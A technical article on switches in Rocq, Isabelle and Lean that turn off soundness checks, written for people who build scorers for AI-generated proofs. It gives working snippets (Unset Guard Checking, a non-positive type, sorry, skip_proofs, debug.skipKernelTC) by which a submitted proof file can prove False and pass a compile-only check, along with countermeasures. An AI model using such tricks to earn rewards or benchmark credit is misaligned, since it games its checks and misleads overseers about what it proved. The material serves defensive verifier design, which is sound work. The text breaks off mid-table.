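# In-file options that switch off soundness checks in Rocq, Isabelle and Lean

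## How a proof file is checked and scored

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language and checking the proofs. Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Lean are three of the best known. *Introduction and Contents*, the opening page of the Rocq reference manual, lists the proof of the four colour theorem and CompCert, a verified compiler for C, among Rocq's flagship projects. Language models now write such proofs too, and when they do, another program usually determines whether a proof earns a reward in training or counts as solving a benchmark problem.

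All three assistants let a source file turn off part of the checking, for example so that a user can try out a definition before its justification is ready. A file that does this may still compile without errors or warnings, and whether it passes depends on how the scoring program runs the assistant and what it checks afterwards.

### From text to kernel

The Rocq Prover manual uses the line `Check 1 + 2 * 2.` to show how Rocq processes input. Rocq first splits the line into seven tokens and arranges them in a tree, with the multiplication below the addition. It then interprets the symbols and fills in whatever the author left implicit, producing an expression in Rocq's core language, `Nat.add (S O) (Nat.mul (S (S O)) (S (S O)))`, where `O` is zero and `S` means "the successor of". This translation is usually called elaboration.

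A definition or theorem goes through the same steps and becomes a declaration, which has a name, a type and usually a body. The declaration then goes to the kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that alone accepts or rejects a proof. For a definition, this happens immediately. Most proofs, though, are written with tactics, which are commands that each carry out part of the reasoning. The kernel receives such a proof only when it is finished, at the closing word `Qed`.

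This arrangement is meant to limit how much code users have to trust. Tactics can be complex, and some have bugs, but the kernel rejects any invalid proof they produce. The Rocq Prover manual calls this separation the de Bruijn criterion.

Lean works through a file in much the same order, one command at a time. Each command can add definitions or notation that change how Lean processes the next. Rocq's kernel tests whether a recursive function terminates, but according to the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, Lean's kernel does not. Lean's elaborator instead has to rewrite recursive functions using basic recursion principles that guarantee termination, and the kernel checks the rewritten version. This difference affects the two systems' switches.

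Isabelle follows a design that Robin Milner devised for an earlier system, Edinburgh LCF. Theorems form a protected data type, and only the kernel's inference rules can construct them. Any theorem in memory has therefore come through the kernel, except those created by oracles, which bypass the inference rules. Because of this design, Isabelle does not need to store the proof.

Rocq and Lean both store compiled files that other files can import. The command `rocq compile` turns a `.v` source file into a compiled `.vo` file, and Lean writes an `.olean` file after its kernel has checked what the source file adds. *Modules*, a chapter of an older Coq tutorial, explains that loading a compiled file is quick because Coq does not type-check the contents again. If a check did not run when a file was compiled, importing the file will not run it.

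### Statements, proofs, axioms and consistency

In Rocq and Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is a term (an expression) of that type. For example, the statement "if P then P" is the type of functions that take a proof of P and return a proof of P. The function that returns its input unchanged has this type, so it is a proof of the statement. Checking a proof therefore means checking that the term has the type given by the statement. In Isabelle, a statement is a logical formula, and a proof is a series of steps that each apply one of the kernel's rules, ending in that formula.

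An axiom is a statement that a file or library declares without proof and that later proofs may use as if it were a theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes Lean's three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, as benign. Any file can declare more, and a theorem that uses an added axiom is only as trustworthy as that axiom. Coq's *Commands* documents the Rocq command `Print Assumptions`, which lists the axioms a theorem depends on, or prints "Closed under the global context" if it finds none.

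A system is consistent if it contains no proof of `False`, the statement that stands for absurdity. The Lean Language Reference defines this precisely for Lean as there being no closed term of type `False` that uses no axioms. A closed term is one that depends on no unstated hypotheses. According to a footnote in the Rocq Prover manual, a compiled library can attach the short name `False` to the statement `True`, so that "False" appears to have a proof. The consistency guarantee covers only the constant whose full name is `Corelib.Init.Logic.False`.

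Consistency matters so much because a proof of `False` is a proof of everything. In Lean the argument takes two lines:

```
theorem anything (P : Prop) (f : False) : P :=
  False.elim f
```

Here `P` is any statement and `f` is a proof of `False`. Proving `P` by cases on `f` requires a proof of `P` for each constructor of the type `False`. `False` has no constructors, so the proof is already complete. Lean provides this step as the rule `False.elim`, and Rocq and Isabelle have equivalents.

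If a file contains one definition that should have failed a check, and `False` can be proved from it, one more line proves the theorem the benchmark asked for. The same line would also prove that theorem's negation and every other theorem in the benchmark, so a score that counts such files no longer measures whether the model can prove anything.

A definition accepted with a check turned off does not always make `False` provable. People sometimes turn off the termination test for a function that does terminate, but for a reason the test cannot recognise. With the test off, however, a successful compile does not show whether the function is harmless or makes `False` provable.

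### The compile-only scorer

A scorer is a program that takes a statement and a generated proof file and returns pass or fail. Its configuration is the exact commands, options and acceptance rule it uses. The same file can pass under one configuration and fail under another, so these details are worth stating.

A scorer that runs Rocq can be misconfigured in several ways, all described in the Rocq Prover manual's chapter on commands. The option `-vos` makes `rocq compile` skip every proof that ends in `Qed`; the manual warns that this is for development only. The option `-type-in-type` makes the logic inconsistent. The interactive program `rocq top` continues after an error by default and exits with an error status only if the user has set a flag for this, so a scorer that feeds files to `rocq top` cannot rely on its exit status. Rocq can also load a start-up script from the user's configuration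 directory before whatever it compiles, unless the command includes `-q`. The scorer's owner controls these settings and can set them once for all submissions.

Comparator, a checking tool listed on Reservoir, the Lean package index, reads its configuration from a short structured text file. The file lists the module that holds the statement, the module that holds the submitted solution, the theorems to compare, and the axioms the solution may use. The last entry determines whether a second kernel, by other developers, also checks the proof.

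The simplest configuration compiles the file and passes it if the exit status is zero. An exit status is the number a program returns to the operating system when it stops, and by convention zero means that no error occurred. This method takes little effort and catches ordinary mistakes, since a syntax error, a failed tactic or a proof term of the wrong type stops the compilation.

A scorer that checks only the exit status can be defeated if the proof assistant lets a file switch off soundness checks. *Controlling typing flags with commands (no attribute)* (SimonBoulier, 2019), a change that Coq's developers merged in August of that year, added commands that let a file turn off three of the kernel's checks, including the termination test. For example, suppose a function is declared to return a proof of `False` but only calls itself on the same argument forever. With the termination test on,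 Rocq rejects the definition and compilation fails. If an earlier line has turned the test off, Rocq reports no error and exits with status zero, just as it would for a correct proof.

Unfinished proofs can also get through. Lean gives a warning, not an error, for `sorry`, a placeholder that closes a goal without a proof. The build should therefore have neither errors nor warnings, according to the Lean Language Reference. Even a clean build covers only the theorem itself. If the theorem depends on a lemma from another file whose proof is a `sorry`, only a list of the theorem's axioms will reveal this.

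There is little direct evidence of how often compile-only scoring has gone wrong. The closest is a May 2025 discussion on the Lean community's chat forum, where Rute (2025) observed that some non-proofs would apparently have passed the automated build of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, on Lean version 4.9.0. They would not have passed the human review that Mathlib also requires, and Rute conceded that printing the axioms or trying to use the lemmas would have exposed them. This is an informal judgement about a handful of cases on one version of Lean, but it is relevant to training runs, where scoring relies on the automated build without a human reviewer.

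A few days later Rute (2025) pointed to two tools that already went further, an autograder by Rob Lewis and SafeVerify by the pseudonymous developer GasStationManager. Neither had official support from Lean's developers, and Rute warned that both might depend on buggy components. Rute proposed an official tool that would check exported proofs in a trusted kernel and track the axioms they use.

### Honest and malicious submissions

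How much a scorer must check beyond the exit status depends on the kind of file it expects. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest from malicious proof attempts. In an honest attempt, the goal is to create a valid proof. The attempt and any tactics or other code it includes may contain mistakes, but not code that clearly serves only to circumvent the system. The manual's example is `debug.skipKernelTC`, an option that makes Lean skip the kernel.

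The manual defines malicious code as code deliberately written to deceive the user, exploit bugs or subvert the system. Subverting the system is a practical possibility because Lean tactics can perform arbitrary actions on the machine that builds the file. The definition expressly includes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed, so such a file counts as malicious even if every line in it is sound.

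The manual also distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. The kernel can settle only whether the proof is valid. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to Lean's kernel, adds that even for this, trusting the kernel and the computer itself is enough only if the proof has been exported and checked separately. Otherwise the user also relies on the parser and the elaborator, and a submitted file can extend both.

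### Where a scorer can look

Apart from the exit status, a scorer has four places in which to look for a switch or its effects:

- In the source text, a filter can search the submitted file for forbidden commands, options and placeholders before the assistant runs.
- In the assumption report, the assistant itself lists what a theorem rests on, through `Print Assumptions` in Rocq, `thm_oracles` in Isabelle and `#print axioms` in Lean.
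- In the compiled proof, a separate program such as `rocqchk` for Rocq or `lean4checker` for Lean can type-check the stored declarations again, outside the session that produced them.
- Against a trusted statement, which the scorer's owner has written, the scorer can compare the theorem that the file actually proves, since a flawless proof of some other theorem deserves no credit.

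## Rocq: switching off the guard, positivity and universe checks

A Rocq file can turn off three kernel checks that help keep the logic consistent. Matching a term's type against the statement is not enough, because a definition can have the right type and still be unsound. The guard check rejects recursive functions that may never return a result, the positivity check rejects data types containing functions that take the same data type as input, and the universe check rejects a type of all types that contains itself.

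### The guard check

In Rocq, the definition of a recursive function, one that calls itself, usually begins with the keyword `Fixpoint`. The guard check requires one of the function's arguments to get smaller at every recursive call. For a natural number, this means the new argument must come from taking the old one apart, so a function that receives `S m` may call itself on `m`.

*Practical Sized Typing for Coq*, a paper on a different way of establishing termination, gives two reasons why proof assistants like Rocq need recursive functions to terminate. Without termination, false statements become provable, and there is no longer a procedure that always settles whether a term proves a given statement. The looping function described earlier in connection with compile-only scoring is an example of the first problem. Coq's manual chapter on commands defines it as follows:

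```
Unset Guard Checking.
Fixpoint f (n : nat) : False := f n.
```

When Rocq checks the body of `f`, it assumes that `f` already has its declared type, `nat -> False`, so `f n` has type `False` and the types agree. But the argument is circular, because the call passes on `n` unchanged, and with the guard check off `f 0` is a proof of `False`. Rocq still reports that `f` is "guarded on 1st argument", the same message it gives for a function that has passed the check.

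The second problem is that the same function can keep compilation from finishing. Rocq unfolds a recursive function only when its decreasing argument starts with a constructor, even when the guard check is off. Since `0` is a constructor, `f 0` unfolds to itself endlessly. The kernel may need to compute such a term to compare two types, so a scorer also needs a time limit.

The function does not have to return `False` to lead to a contradiction. Suppose a file defines `g` on the natural numbers by `g n := S (g n)`. Then `g 0` unfolds to `S (g 0)`, so Rocq can prove that `g 0` equals its own successor. A short induction proves that no natural number equals its own successor, so `False` follows. Coq's *typing_flags.v*, a test file for these switches, defines a function from numbers to numbers whose value at `n` is its own value at `n`. This function never returns either, but it does not by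 itself lead to a contradiction, since its value could be zero everywhere.

The check is more permissive than the rule about successors suggests. For example, Rocq accepts a division function that calls itself on `minus k n`, because the checker examines the definition of `minus` and finds that the result is always `k` or a part of `k`. This kind of analysis is difficult to get right, and Rocq's release notes for version 9.1 (September 2025) list several repairs to the guard check. Before these repairs, the check failed to detect some unguarded uses of the function in arguments other than the decreasing one, and its analysis of nested pattern matches was incomplete. Both faults made the logic inconsistent even with the check switched on, so the version of Rocq a scorer runs matters.

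The guard check also covers definitions of infinite objects, such as streams (endless lists). It requires each definition to keep producing elements. The test file turns the check off for a stream defined as equal to itself, which never produces a first element.

### The positivity check

An inductive type is a data type defined by listing its constructors. The natural numbers have two, `O` and `S`. The constructor `S` takes a natural number as its argument, which is safe because each number is built from one that already exists. A constructor may also take a function that returns elements of the type, as in a tree with one branch for every natural number.

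What the positivity check forbids is a constructor that takes a function whose input has the type being defined. Such a function must work on every element of the type, including elements that can only be built from the function itself. The simplest harmful case is a constructor that takes a function from the new type to `False`:

```
Unset Positivity Checking.
Inductive bad : Type := mk : (bad -> False) -> bad.
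Definition h (b : bad) : False :=
  match b with mk k => k b end.
Definition contradiction : False := h (mk h).
```

The derivation of `False` goes as follows:

1. Take any element `b` of `bad`. It must have the form `mk k`, where `k` is a function from `bad` to `False`.
2. Apply `k` to `b` itself. The result has type `False`. This works for any `b`, so it defines a function `h` from `bad` to `False`, and `bad` therefore has no elements.
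3. The function `h` has exactly the type that `mk` accepts, so `mk h` is an element of `bad`.
4. Apply `h` to `mk h`. The result is a proof of `False`.

None of these definitions is recursive, so the guard check has nothing to reject. Yet computing `h (mk h)` never ends, because the pattern match reduces it to itself. The construction resembles Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves, with self-application in place of self-membership.

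Definitions of this kind come up in practice, for example in higher-order abstract syntax, where Rocq's own functions represent the functions of a small language. This avoids having to deal with variable names. In *Can you avoid positivity issues with indexing?*, a thread on the Coq discussion forum, a user turned off the positivity check to try out such a type, `term n`, indexed by `n`. One constructor, `lam`, turns a function from `term n` to `term n` into a `term (S n)`, so the function and the result have different indices. Another, `lift`, turns a `term (S n)` back into a `term n`.

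A reply in the thread explained why the numbering does not help. Applying `lam` and then `lift` gives every function from `term n` to `term n` its own element of `term n`. This is impossible because `term n` has at least two elements, and any type with two or more elements has more functions to itself than elements. The definition is therefore inconsistent. The contradiction is less obvious than with `bad`, and a person reading the file could easily miss it.

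Rocq's rule is also stricter than it needs to be to exclude `bad`. The type `Cor` in the test file has a constructor that takes a function of type `(Cor -> list nat) -> list nat`, so `Cor` is the input of a function that is itself an input. Some types of this shape lead to a contradiction in Rocq, such as the one with `Prop`, the type of propositions, in place of `list nat`. Others do not, but the positivity check rejects them all.

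### The universe check

Types in Rocq are terms, so every type has a type. The type of `nat` is `Set`, and the type of `Set` is `Type`. To avoid a type that contains itself, Rocq arranges these large types, called universes, in numbered levels, and each `Type` belongs to a `Type` at a higher level. Users normally write `Type` without a number. Rocq then collects conditions such as "level i is below level j" and rejects a declaration if the conditions cannot all hold.

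The test file has a short example, `let t := Type in (t : t)`. Rocq would accept `Type : Type` because it can silently assign a different level to each occurrence. The `let` binds `t` to `Type` at a single level, which would have to be below itself, so Rocq rejects the definition unless the universe check is off.

The contradiction takes more work than in the other two cases. Jean-Yves Girard found it in 1972, by adapting an older paradox about the set of all ordinal numbers. It concerns well-founded orderings, which are types with an order relation in which no sequence can go down forever. The natural numbers with "less than" are an example. If there is a type of all types, one can form a type Ω of all well-founded orderings. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

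1. Call an ordering A smaller than an ordering B if A fits, with its order preserved, into the part of B below some element of B. With this relation, Ω is itself a well-founded ordering.
2. Every well-founded ordering A is smaller than Ω. To see this, send each element a of A to the ordering that consists of the elements below a. All of these orderings are smaller than A, and A is an element of Ω.
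3. Since Ω is a well-founded ordering, step 2 applies to Ω, and Ω is smaller than itself.
4. The sequence Ω, Ω, Ω and so on now goes down forever, which contradicts step 1.

With the universe check on, the argument fails at step 3. The type of all well-founded orderings at one level belongs to the next level up, so it is not one of its own elements.

In 1995 Antonius Hurkens published a much shorter version that doesn't use orderings. He defines a type U by quantifying over all types, including U itself. This lets him attach to each element x of U a collection of properties that elements of U may have, and find an element for any such collection. The precise version needs a translation between the two, which this outline omits. An element y is a predecessor of x if y has every property in x's collection. A property is inductive if every element whose collection contains that property also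 has it.

Now let ω be an element whose collection consists of exactly the inductive properties. By the definition of "inductive", ω has every inductive property. It therefore has every property in its own collection, so it is a predecessor of itself. But "is not a predecessor of itself" is an inductive property. If x's collection contains this property, then x cannot be its own predecessor, because it would then have every property in its collection, including this one. So ω is also not a predecessor of itself, which is a contradiction. The universe check blocks the argument at the start, because it places U above all the types that U's definition quantifies over.

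Rocq's standard library includes several versions of this proof in the file `Hurkens.v`, so a user can misuse the switch without rediscovering it. According to Coq's manual, turning off the guard or positivity check "can break" consistency, whereas turning off the universe check "breaks" it. Even one wrong universe level is enough to break consistency. Rocq's release notes for version 8.11.0 record the repair of a fault that made the universe directly above `Set` its own type, which led to a proof of `False`.

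### The switches and their scope

A user can turn off each check within a file, either for a single declaration or for everything that follows. The universe check also has a command-line option that turns it off for the whole run.

| Check | Flag, for later declarations | Attribute, for one declaration | Command-line option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | `Unset Guard Checking.` | `#[bypass_check(guard)]` | none of its own |
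| Positivity | `Unset Positivity Checking.` | `#[bypass_check(positivity)]` | none of its own |
| Universe | `Unset Universe Checking.` | `#[bypass_check(universes)]` | `-type-in-type` |

The same command with `Set` in place of `Unset` turns a check back on, and `Print Typing Flags` displays the current settings. Turning a check back on does not affect what Rocq has already accepted. For example, Coq's test file turns off the guard check to define a function `f` and the universe check to define a function `g`, and turns each check back on after the definition. Rocq then rejects a copy of `g` under a new name, as it should, but with all three checks on it still accepts a new type, `Box`, that mentions both `f` and `g`.

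A generated proof can likewise turn a check off, prove `False`, turn the check back on, and then prove the required theorem from `False`. `Print Typing Flags` shows nothing unusual at the end of the file, so a scorer learns little by checking the settings after compilation.

The `bypass_check` attribute goes directly before a declaration. According to *attributes.ml* in Rocq 9.2, Rocq takes the current settings, changes the ones the attribute names, and uses the result for that declaration only. The attribute accepts `guard`, `positivity` and `universes`, each with an optional `yes` or `no`, and anything else is an error. For example, `bypass_check(guard=no)` turns the guard check back on for one declaration in a file that has turned it off. The attribute also works on declarations completed with tactics. The tests include a recursive function whose tactic proof only calls the function itself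 and ends with the usual `Qed`.

A file cannot change the flags inside a section, which is a block with its own local variables and definitions. When a section closes, Rocq rewrites the remaining declarations so that they no longer refer to anything local. Coq's *bug_14317.v* tests that `Unset Guard Checking` fails inside a section, and commented-out code in the file suggests why. In that code, a local function loops forever to produce `False`, the file turns the guard check back on, and an ordinary definition then uses the function. When the section closed, the function would become part of that definition, but Rocq's recorded setting would still show that the guard check was on.

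Modules, by contrast, may contain changes to the flags. A change with the prefix `Local` should last only until the end of the module. Vasilev (2026) reported a bug that left the universe check off afterwards, which has since been fixed in packages of version 9.3.0.

### The settings stored with each declaration

Rocq records the settings under which the kernel checked each constant and inductive type. *Module Declarations*, in the kernel's code documentation, lists eleven fields in this record, three of which, `check_guarded`, `check_positive` and `check_universes`, correspond to the three checks. If `check_guarded` is false, the kernel assumed that the recursive function always returns a result. If `check_positive` is false, it assumed that the inductive type is positive. If `check_universes` is false, it did not check the conditions on universe levels. Several of the other fields affect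 only how the kernel computes, such as whether it may use compiled code.

All three checks are on in the default settings, which are listed in Rocq's *declareops.ml*. The same file shows that when Rocq copies a declaration, the copy keeps the original's settings. Rocq makes such copies when it applies a functor, which is a module that takes other modules as parameters. The copies are the declarations inside the functor with the parameters filled in.

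According to the documentation, the record exists so that Rocq can display the settings to the user. It contains the settings and not the results of checks, because a check that is off produces no result. A valid function therefore has `check_guarded` set to false if the file defines it after `Unset Guard Checking`. The test file includes one such function, which is not recursive.

The record also covers only its own declaration. In the example with `f`, a file could turn the guard check back on and define a constant as `f 0`, which is a proof of `False`. The constant's record would show all three checks on, and only the record of `f` would show that the guard check was off. To determine whether a theorem is sound, a program has to follow the theorem's dependencies and read each record. `Print Assumptions` does this, though Coq's *critical-bugs.md* lists cases in which it misses a setting.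 Rocq's separate checker also uses the stored settings to decide which checks to repeat.

### How the commands came into Coq

SimonBoulier proposed these commands in pull request 10291, opened on 3 June 2019. The proposal split an existing internal kernel setting, `check_guarded`, in two so that users could turn off the guard and positivity checks separately. The proposal also added `Print Typing Flags` and improved the output of `Print Assumptions`.

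An earlier proposal, number 9004, also included attributes for single declarations. SimonBoulier left them out of the new one, calling them "trickier". They came later, and Rocq's *Module Attributes*, in the code documentation for version 8.13, already includes an attribute for typing flags.

SkySkimmer, the reviewer who merged the change on 20 August, wrote that it had been open for months and that "the changes don't look especially dangerous". This is understandable, because nothing changes for people who don't use the commands, and people who use them in their own files know what they have turned off. A scorer is in a different position because it receives files from someone else.

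The commands appeared in version 8.11, whose release notes date from November 2019. The notes call the commands unsafe and describe the universe flag as a local version of `-type-in-type`. With that command-line option, a user who needed one definition that broke the rules on universe levels had to give up the check for the whole file. The flag let users turn off the check for that definition alone, which was probably its purpose.

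Some users were evidently prepared to install extra code to turn off the checks. Rocq's *coq-typing-flags* (2019), which lists a separate add-on for doing so, was published on 2 November 2019, a few weeks before the 8.11 notes.

### Why people use the switches

As an example of a terminating function that the guard check does not recognise, Coq's manual uses the Ackermann function, which takes two natural numbers and grows extremely fast. Three equations define it:

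- A(0, n) = n + 1
- A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1)
- A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))

The Ackermann function always terminates, because each call either lowers the first argument or keeps it the same and lowers the second. The guard check, however, requires a single argument that gets smaller at every call. The first argument stays the same in the inner call of the last equation, A(m + 1, n), and the second goes from 0 to 1 in the middle equation. Rocq therefore rejects the function when it is written as one recursion on two arguments. With `Unset Guard Checking`, Rocq accepts the definition, and `Print Assumptions` then reports that `ackermann` is assumed to be guarded.

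The manual also explains how to write the function without the switch, by placing one recursive function inside another. The idea looks like this:

```
Fixpoint A (m : nat) : nat -> nat :=
  match m with
  | 0 => S
  | S k =>
      fix row (j : nat) : nat :=
        match j with
        | 0 => A k 1
        | S i => A k (row i)
        end
  end.
```

The outer function `A` calls itself only on `k`, which is smaller than `m`. The inner function `row` computes the values for a fixed first argument and calls itself only on `i`, which is smaller than `j`. The troublesome call A(m + 1, n) has become `row i`, so each function now has an argument that decreases at every recursive call.

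Most terminating functions that people write can be put into a form that Rocq accepts, though some need a separate termination proof. A scorer that rejects every use of the switch will reject some sound files. The theorems in those files usually remain provable, but the model has to find a form that Rocq accepts.

Research on type theory is another reason to switch off checks. In *Allowing large elimination*, a thread on the Rocq forum, a user wanted to find out whether relaxing one more of the kernel's rules would be enough to produce a paradox, so an inconsistent file would have been a useful result. The rule prevents a function from inspecting a proof of "A or B" and returning `true` or `false` depending on which side the proof established. The user had found the three flags but none for this rule. The person who replied did not know of one either, and suggested declaring the missing principle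 as an axiom and using rewrite rules to make it compute.

### Other ways to change what Rocq assumes

A file can introduce an unproved result without turning off any check. The single line `Axiom shortcut : False.` makes everything provable. Writing `Admitted` in place of `Qed` ends an unfinished proof and turns its statement into an axiom. Neither needs a command-line option. In both cases, the kernel stores a constant that has a type but no body.

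Many ordinary Rocq developments assume the law of the excluded middle as an axiom, so a scorer cannot ban all axioms and needs a list of permitted ones.

Another field in the kernel's record, `allow_uip`, concerns the uniqueness of identity proofs (UIP), the principle that any two proofs of the same equation are equal. UIP is compatible with Rocq's logic as an axiom. The command `Set Definitional UIP`, which can also be used inside a file, lets the kernel use the principle when it computes. The setting is off by default, and the developers note in Rocq's kernel documentation that it "breaks termination". With it on, type-checking may run forever, which is a different problem from a proof of `False`.

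Rewrite rules let a user add to the kernel's computation rules. A file declares a symbol, which is a constant without a definition, and then gives rules for replacing expressions that contain it. The kernel treats the two sides of a rule as equal without requiring a proof. Rocq does not guarantee that the rules terminate, and a symbol can have any type, including `False`, so declaring one can introduce an inconsistency, just as an axiom can. Unlike the other features so far, rewrite rules are available only if the command line includes `-allow-rewrite-rules`. A scorer that omits this option does not need to check for them.

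The option `-impredicative-set` is also available only on the command line. It lets a type in `Set` quantify over all types in `Set`, including itself, which is consistent on its own but conflicts with some common classical axioms. The command-line restriction protects a scorer only if the model doesn't control the command line. Rocq projects often keep their options in a file called `_CoqProject`, which the build tools read. If a scorer accepts a whole project from the model and uses its build files, the model can choose these options too.

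The most far-reaching option is to load a plugin, an add-on written in OCaml, like Rocq itself. A file does this with the command `Declare ML Module` or by importing a compiled library that contains that command. A scorer cannot forbid plugins altogether, because many ordinary tactics come from them. But a plugin runs in the same process as the kernel, so its code can in principle alter anything the process does, including what it reports about a theorem.

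Coq's manual explains that Rocq finds plugins by name through findlib, OCaml's package manager for installed libraries, so a single submitted text file can load only plugins already on the machine. Rocq takes any extra directories to search for OCaml code from the command-line option `-I`. The `Drop` command opens an OCaml prompt inside Rocq, but it works only in a special interactive program for Rocq's developers, not under `rocq compile`. A scorer is therefore reasonably safe from foreign plugins if it accepts one source file and controls the installed packages, but not if it builds and installs whatever a submission contains.

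## Isabelle: quick_and_dirty, skip_proofs and sorry

Isabelle has no equivalent of Rocq's guard, positivity and universe flags, because its kernel does not run those checks. In Isabelle/HOL, the version most people use, recursive functions and data types come from packages, which are programs that translate the user's definition into more basic ones and then prove the properties the user expects, such as the equations of a recursive function. If one of these proofs fails, the definition fails too. Isabelle's switches let a user skip proofs, including some that packages carry out.

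### Theorems and oracles

Isabelle's kernel and most of its proof tools are written in ML, a language that Milner's group created for Edinburgh LCF. In LCF, users also defined their theories and carried out their proofs in ML. In *System integration*, wenzelm explains that Isabelle has moved away from this. Users now write theories and proofs in a separate language, Isar, and ML is reserved for implementing and extending the system.

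Isabelle represents theorems as values of a protected ML type called `thm`, which kernel functions create. For example, `Thm.assume` takes a statement A and returns the theorem that A holds under the assumption A. `Thm.implies_elim` takes the theorems "A implies B" and A, and returns the theorem B. It raises an error if the second theorem does not match the premise of the first. Even a complex proof tactic has to produce its result through calls like these.

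By default, Isabelle does not store complete proofs, so an ordinary build leaves no proof for another program to check. The option `record_proofs` sets how much Isabelle stores, on a scale from 0 to 2, and only level 2 keeps complete proofs. At every level, Isabelle keeps the names of any oracles a theorem depends on.

An oracle is a function whose output the kernel accepts as a theorem without any inference. Urban (2019), in *Writing an Oracle (TBD)*, part of a tutorial on programming Isabelle, recommends oracles to readers who want to use a fast decision procedure and do not care whether it is sound. The tutorial's example oracle handles formulas that contain only propositional variables and equivalences, such as "P = (Q = P) = Q". It translates the formula into a string and passes it to an external solver. If the solver returns "true", the oracle returns the formula unchanged and the kernel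 makes it a theorem, so a bug in the solver can turn a false formula into a theorem. Isabelle marks each theorem made this way, and every theorem derived from it, with the oracle's name.

### What sorry does

In an Isabelle theory, `sorry` stands in place of a proof:

```
lemma wrong: "(2::nat) + 2 = 5"
  sorry
```

The oracle behind it is called `skip_proof`. Makarius (2024), in *Pure/skip_proof.ML*, defines this oracle as the identity function. (Makarius Wenzel, Isabelle's main developer, also signs his work as wenzelm.) The oracle returns whatever statement it receives, so it can turn any statement that type-checks into a theorem. Isabelle applies it through a tactic called `cheat_tac`, which works as follows:

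1. It takes the open goal C and the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ that are in force at that point in the proof.
2. It forms the statement "A₁ to Aₙ together imply C", and the oracle makes this a theorem.
3. It uses the kernel's ordinary rules for assumptions and implications to derive C from that theorem under the same assumptions.
4. It closes the goal with the result.

Only step 2 bypasses the kernel's rules. In an older version of *Pure/skip_proof.ML* by Makarius, the oracle asserted a single variable that could stand for any proposition, and the tactic then matched it with the goal.

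Isabelle accepts `sorry` only if the session is interactive or the option `quick_and_dirty` is on. Otherwise it stops with the error "Cheating requires quick_and_dirty mode!" This rule appears in *clarified Skip_Proof.cheat_tac*, a 2013 change to Isabelle's source code. A batch build, started with `isabelle build`, is not interactive, so with default settings the lemma above makes it fail, whereas Lean would only give a warning.

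A scorer that feeds proofs into an interactive session, for example to avoid the start-up time of a build, loses this protection. An interactive session can also display a finished theorem even though one of its steps has failed, because Isabelle checks proof steps in parallel and assumes that earlier steps will succeed. In a batch build, the failed step makes the whole build fail.

Even a default batch build accepts the command `oops`, which abandons a proof. According to an older copy of the Isar manual, `sorry` fakes a proof, whereas `oops` returns to the theory level and produces no theorem. Authors use `oops` to discuss incomplete or wrong proof attempts in a document. If a generated file states the benchmark's theorem and follows it with `oops`, the build succeeds but the theorem does not exist, so a scorer has to look it up after the build.

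### Proofs that packages omit

The `quick_and_dirty` option, which is off by default, allows `sorry` in batch builds. It also affects packages. Isabelle's options file describes it this way: "if true then some tools will OMIT some proofs".

An early version of Isabelle's *Pure/Isar/skip_proof.ML* contains a function that packages can call to prove a statement with their own tactics. If `quick_and_dirty` is on, the function ignores those tactics and uses `cheat_tac` instead, which produces the theorem faster.

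As a result, a theorem can depend on `skip_proof` even if the word `sorry` appears nowhere in the file. This theory is an example:

```
fun zero_of :: "'b ⇒ nat" where
  "zero_of x = 0"

theorem same_zero: "zero_of True = zero_of False"
  by simp
```

The function `zero_of` returns 0 for every input, so the theorem is true, and `simp` proves it by using the equation `zero_of x = 0` to replace both sides with 0. The function package normally derives this equation from a more basic definition, but with `quick_and_dirty` on, it takes some of the facts it needs from the oracle. The theorem `same_zero` inherits the mark, and `Thm_Deps.has_skip_proof`, an ML function that checks for the oracle, returns true. A user who tried this with a very similar function found that the same test passed in the interactive session and failed in the build, presumably because the option was on only for the build.

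`same_zero` carries the same mark that a `sorry` would leave, although nothing is wrong with the theorem. A scorer's owner might turn on `quick_and_dirty` so that unfinished helper lemmas don't stop the build, and then reject any main theorem that depends on `skip_proof`. That check would also reject sound proofs about functions defined in the file. With the option off, the packages carry out their proofs, so the mark is informative again.

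The omitted proofs can also catch bugs in the packages themselves. If a bug causes a package to generate a false equation, the proof normally fails and the user sees an error. With `quick_and_dirty` on, the false equation could become a theorem.

### Passing over whole proofs

The option `skip_proofs` goes further. It makes Isabelle treat every proof as if the author had written `sorry`, whatever the file contains. Consider the false lemma from before, this time with an attempted proof:

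```
lemma wrong: "(2::nat) + 2 = 5"
  by simp
```

`simp` normally fails here because it evaluates the sum to 4, not 5. With `skip_proofs` on, Isabelle accepts the lemma without running `simp`.

The code that does this is in Isabelle's top level, the program that executes a theory's commands one after another. According to the version of April 2024 by wenzelm, the following happens when a command such as `lemma` opens a proof:

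1. The top level checks that `skip_proofs` is on and that the build is not producing a PDF document. If either condition fails, it runs the proof normally.
2. It checks whether the goal is schematic, meaning that the statement contains unknowns for the proof to fill in. It cannot skip such a proof, because the final statement is not yet known, so it gives a warning and runs the proof.
3. For any other goal, it calls the same function as `sorry` and stores the resulting theorem.
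4. It passes over the commands in the proof without executing them until it reaches the end of the proof.

The theorem then carries the mark `skip_proof`. The mark is the same whether the file had a `sorry`, a valid proof that Isabelle did not run, or a proof that would have failed.

The `skip_proofs` option first appears in the sources of Isabelle (2004). For some years it worked in a batch build only together with `quick_and_dirty`, because the skipped proofs had to satisfy the rule for `sorry`. Isabelle's *more ambitious Goal.skip_proofs* (2013) removed the need for `quick_and_dirty`. Since then, the top level has called the `sorry` function as if the session were interactive, even when it is not. Isabelle's developers could then remove `quick_and_dirty` from a test session that had needed both options. Turning off `quick_and_dirty` therefore gives a scorer no protection against `skip_proofs`.

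The same change extended `skip_proofs` to many proofs that packages and other tools carry out internally. These proofs have no text in the theory. Isabelle skips such a proof only if its goal contains no unknowns, the tool does not need the result immediately, and parallel proof checking is available.

A few months later, Isabelle's *clarified Proofterm.proofs vs. Goal.skip_proofs* (2013) added an exception. If Isabelle is recording full proofs, it ignores `skip_proofs` and warns "Proof terms enabled -- cannot skip proofs". A scorer could set `record_proofs` to 2 as a safeguard, though recording full proofs slows the build.

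### Where the options can be set

Isabelle organises theories into sessions, which are roughly what other systems call projects. A file named `ROOT` lists the sessions in a directory, the theories in each and the options for building them. The options can come from several places:

| Place | `quick_and_dirty` | `skip_proofs` |
|---|---|---|
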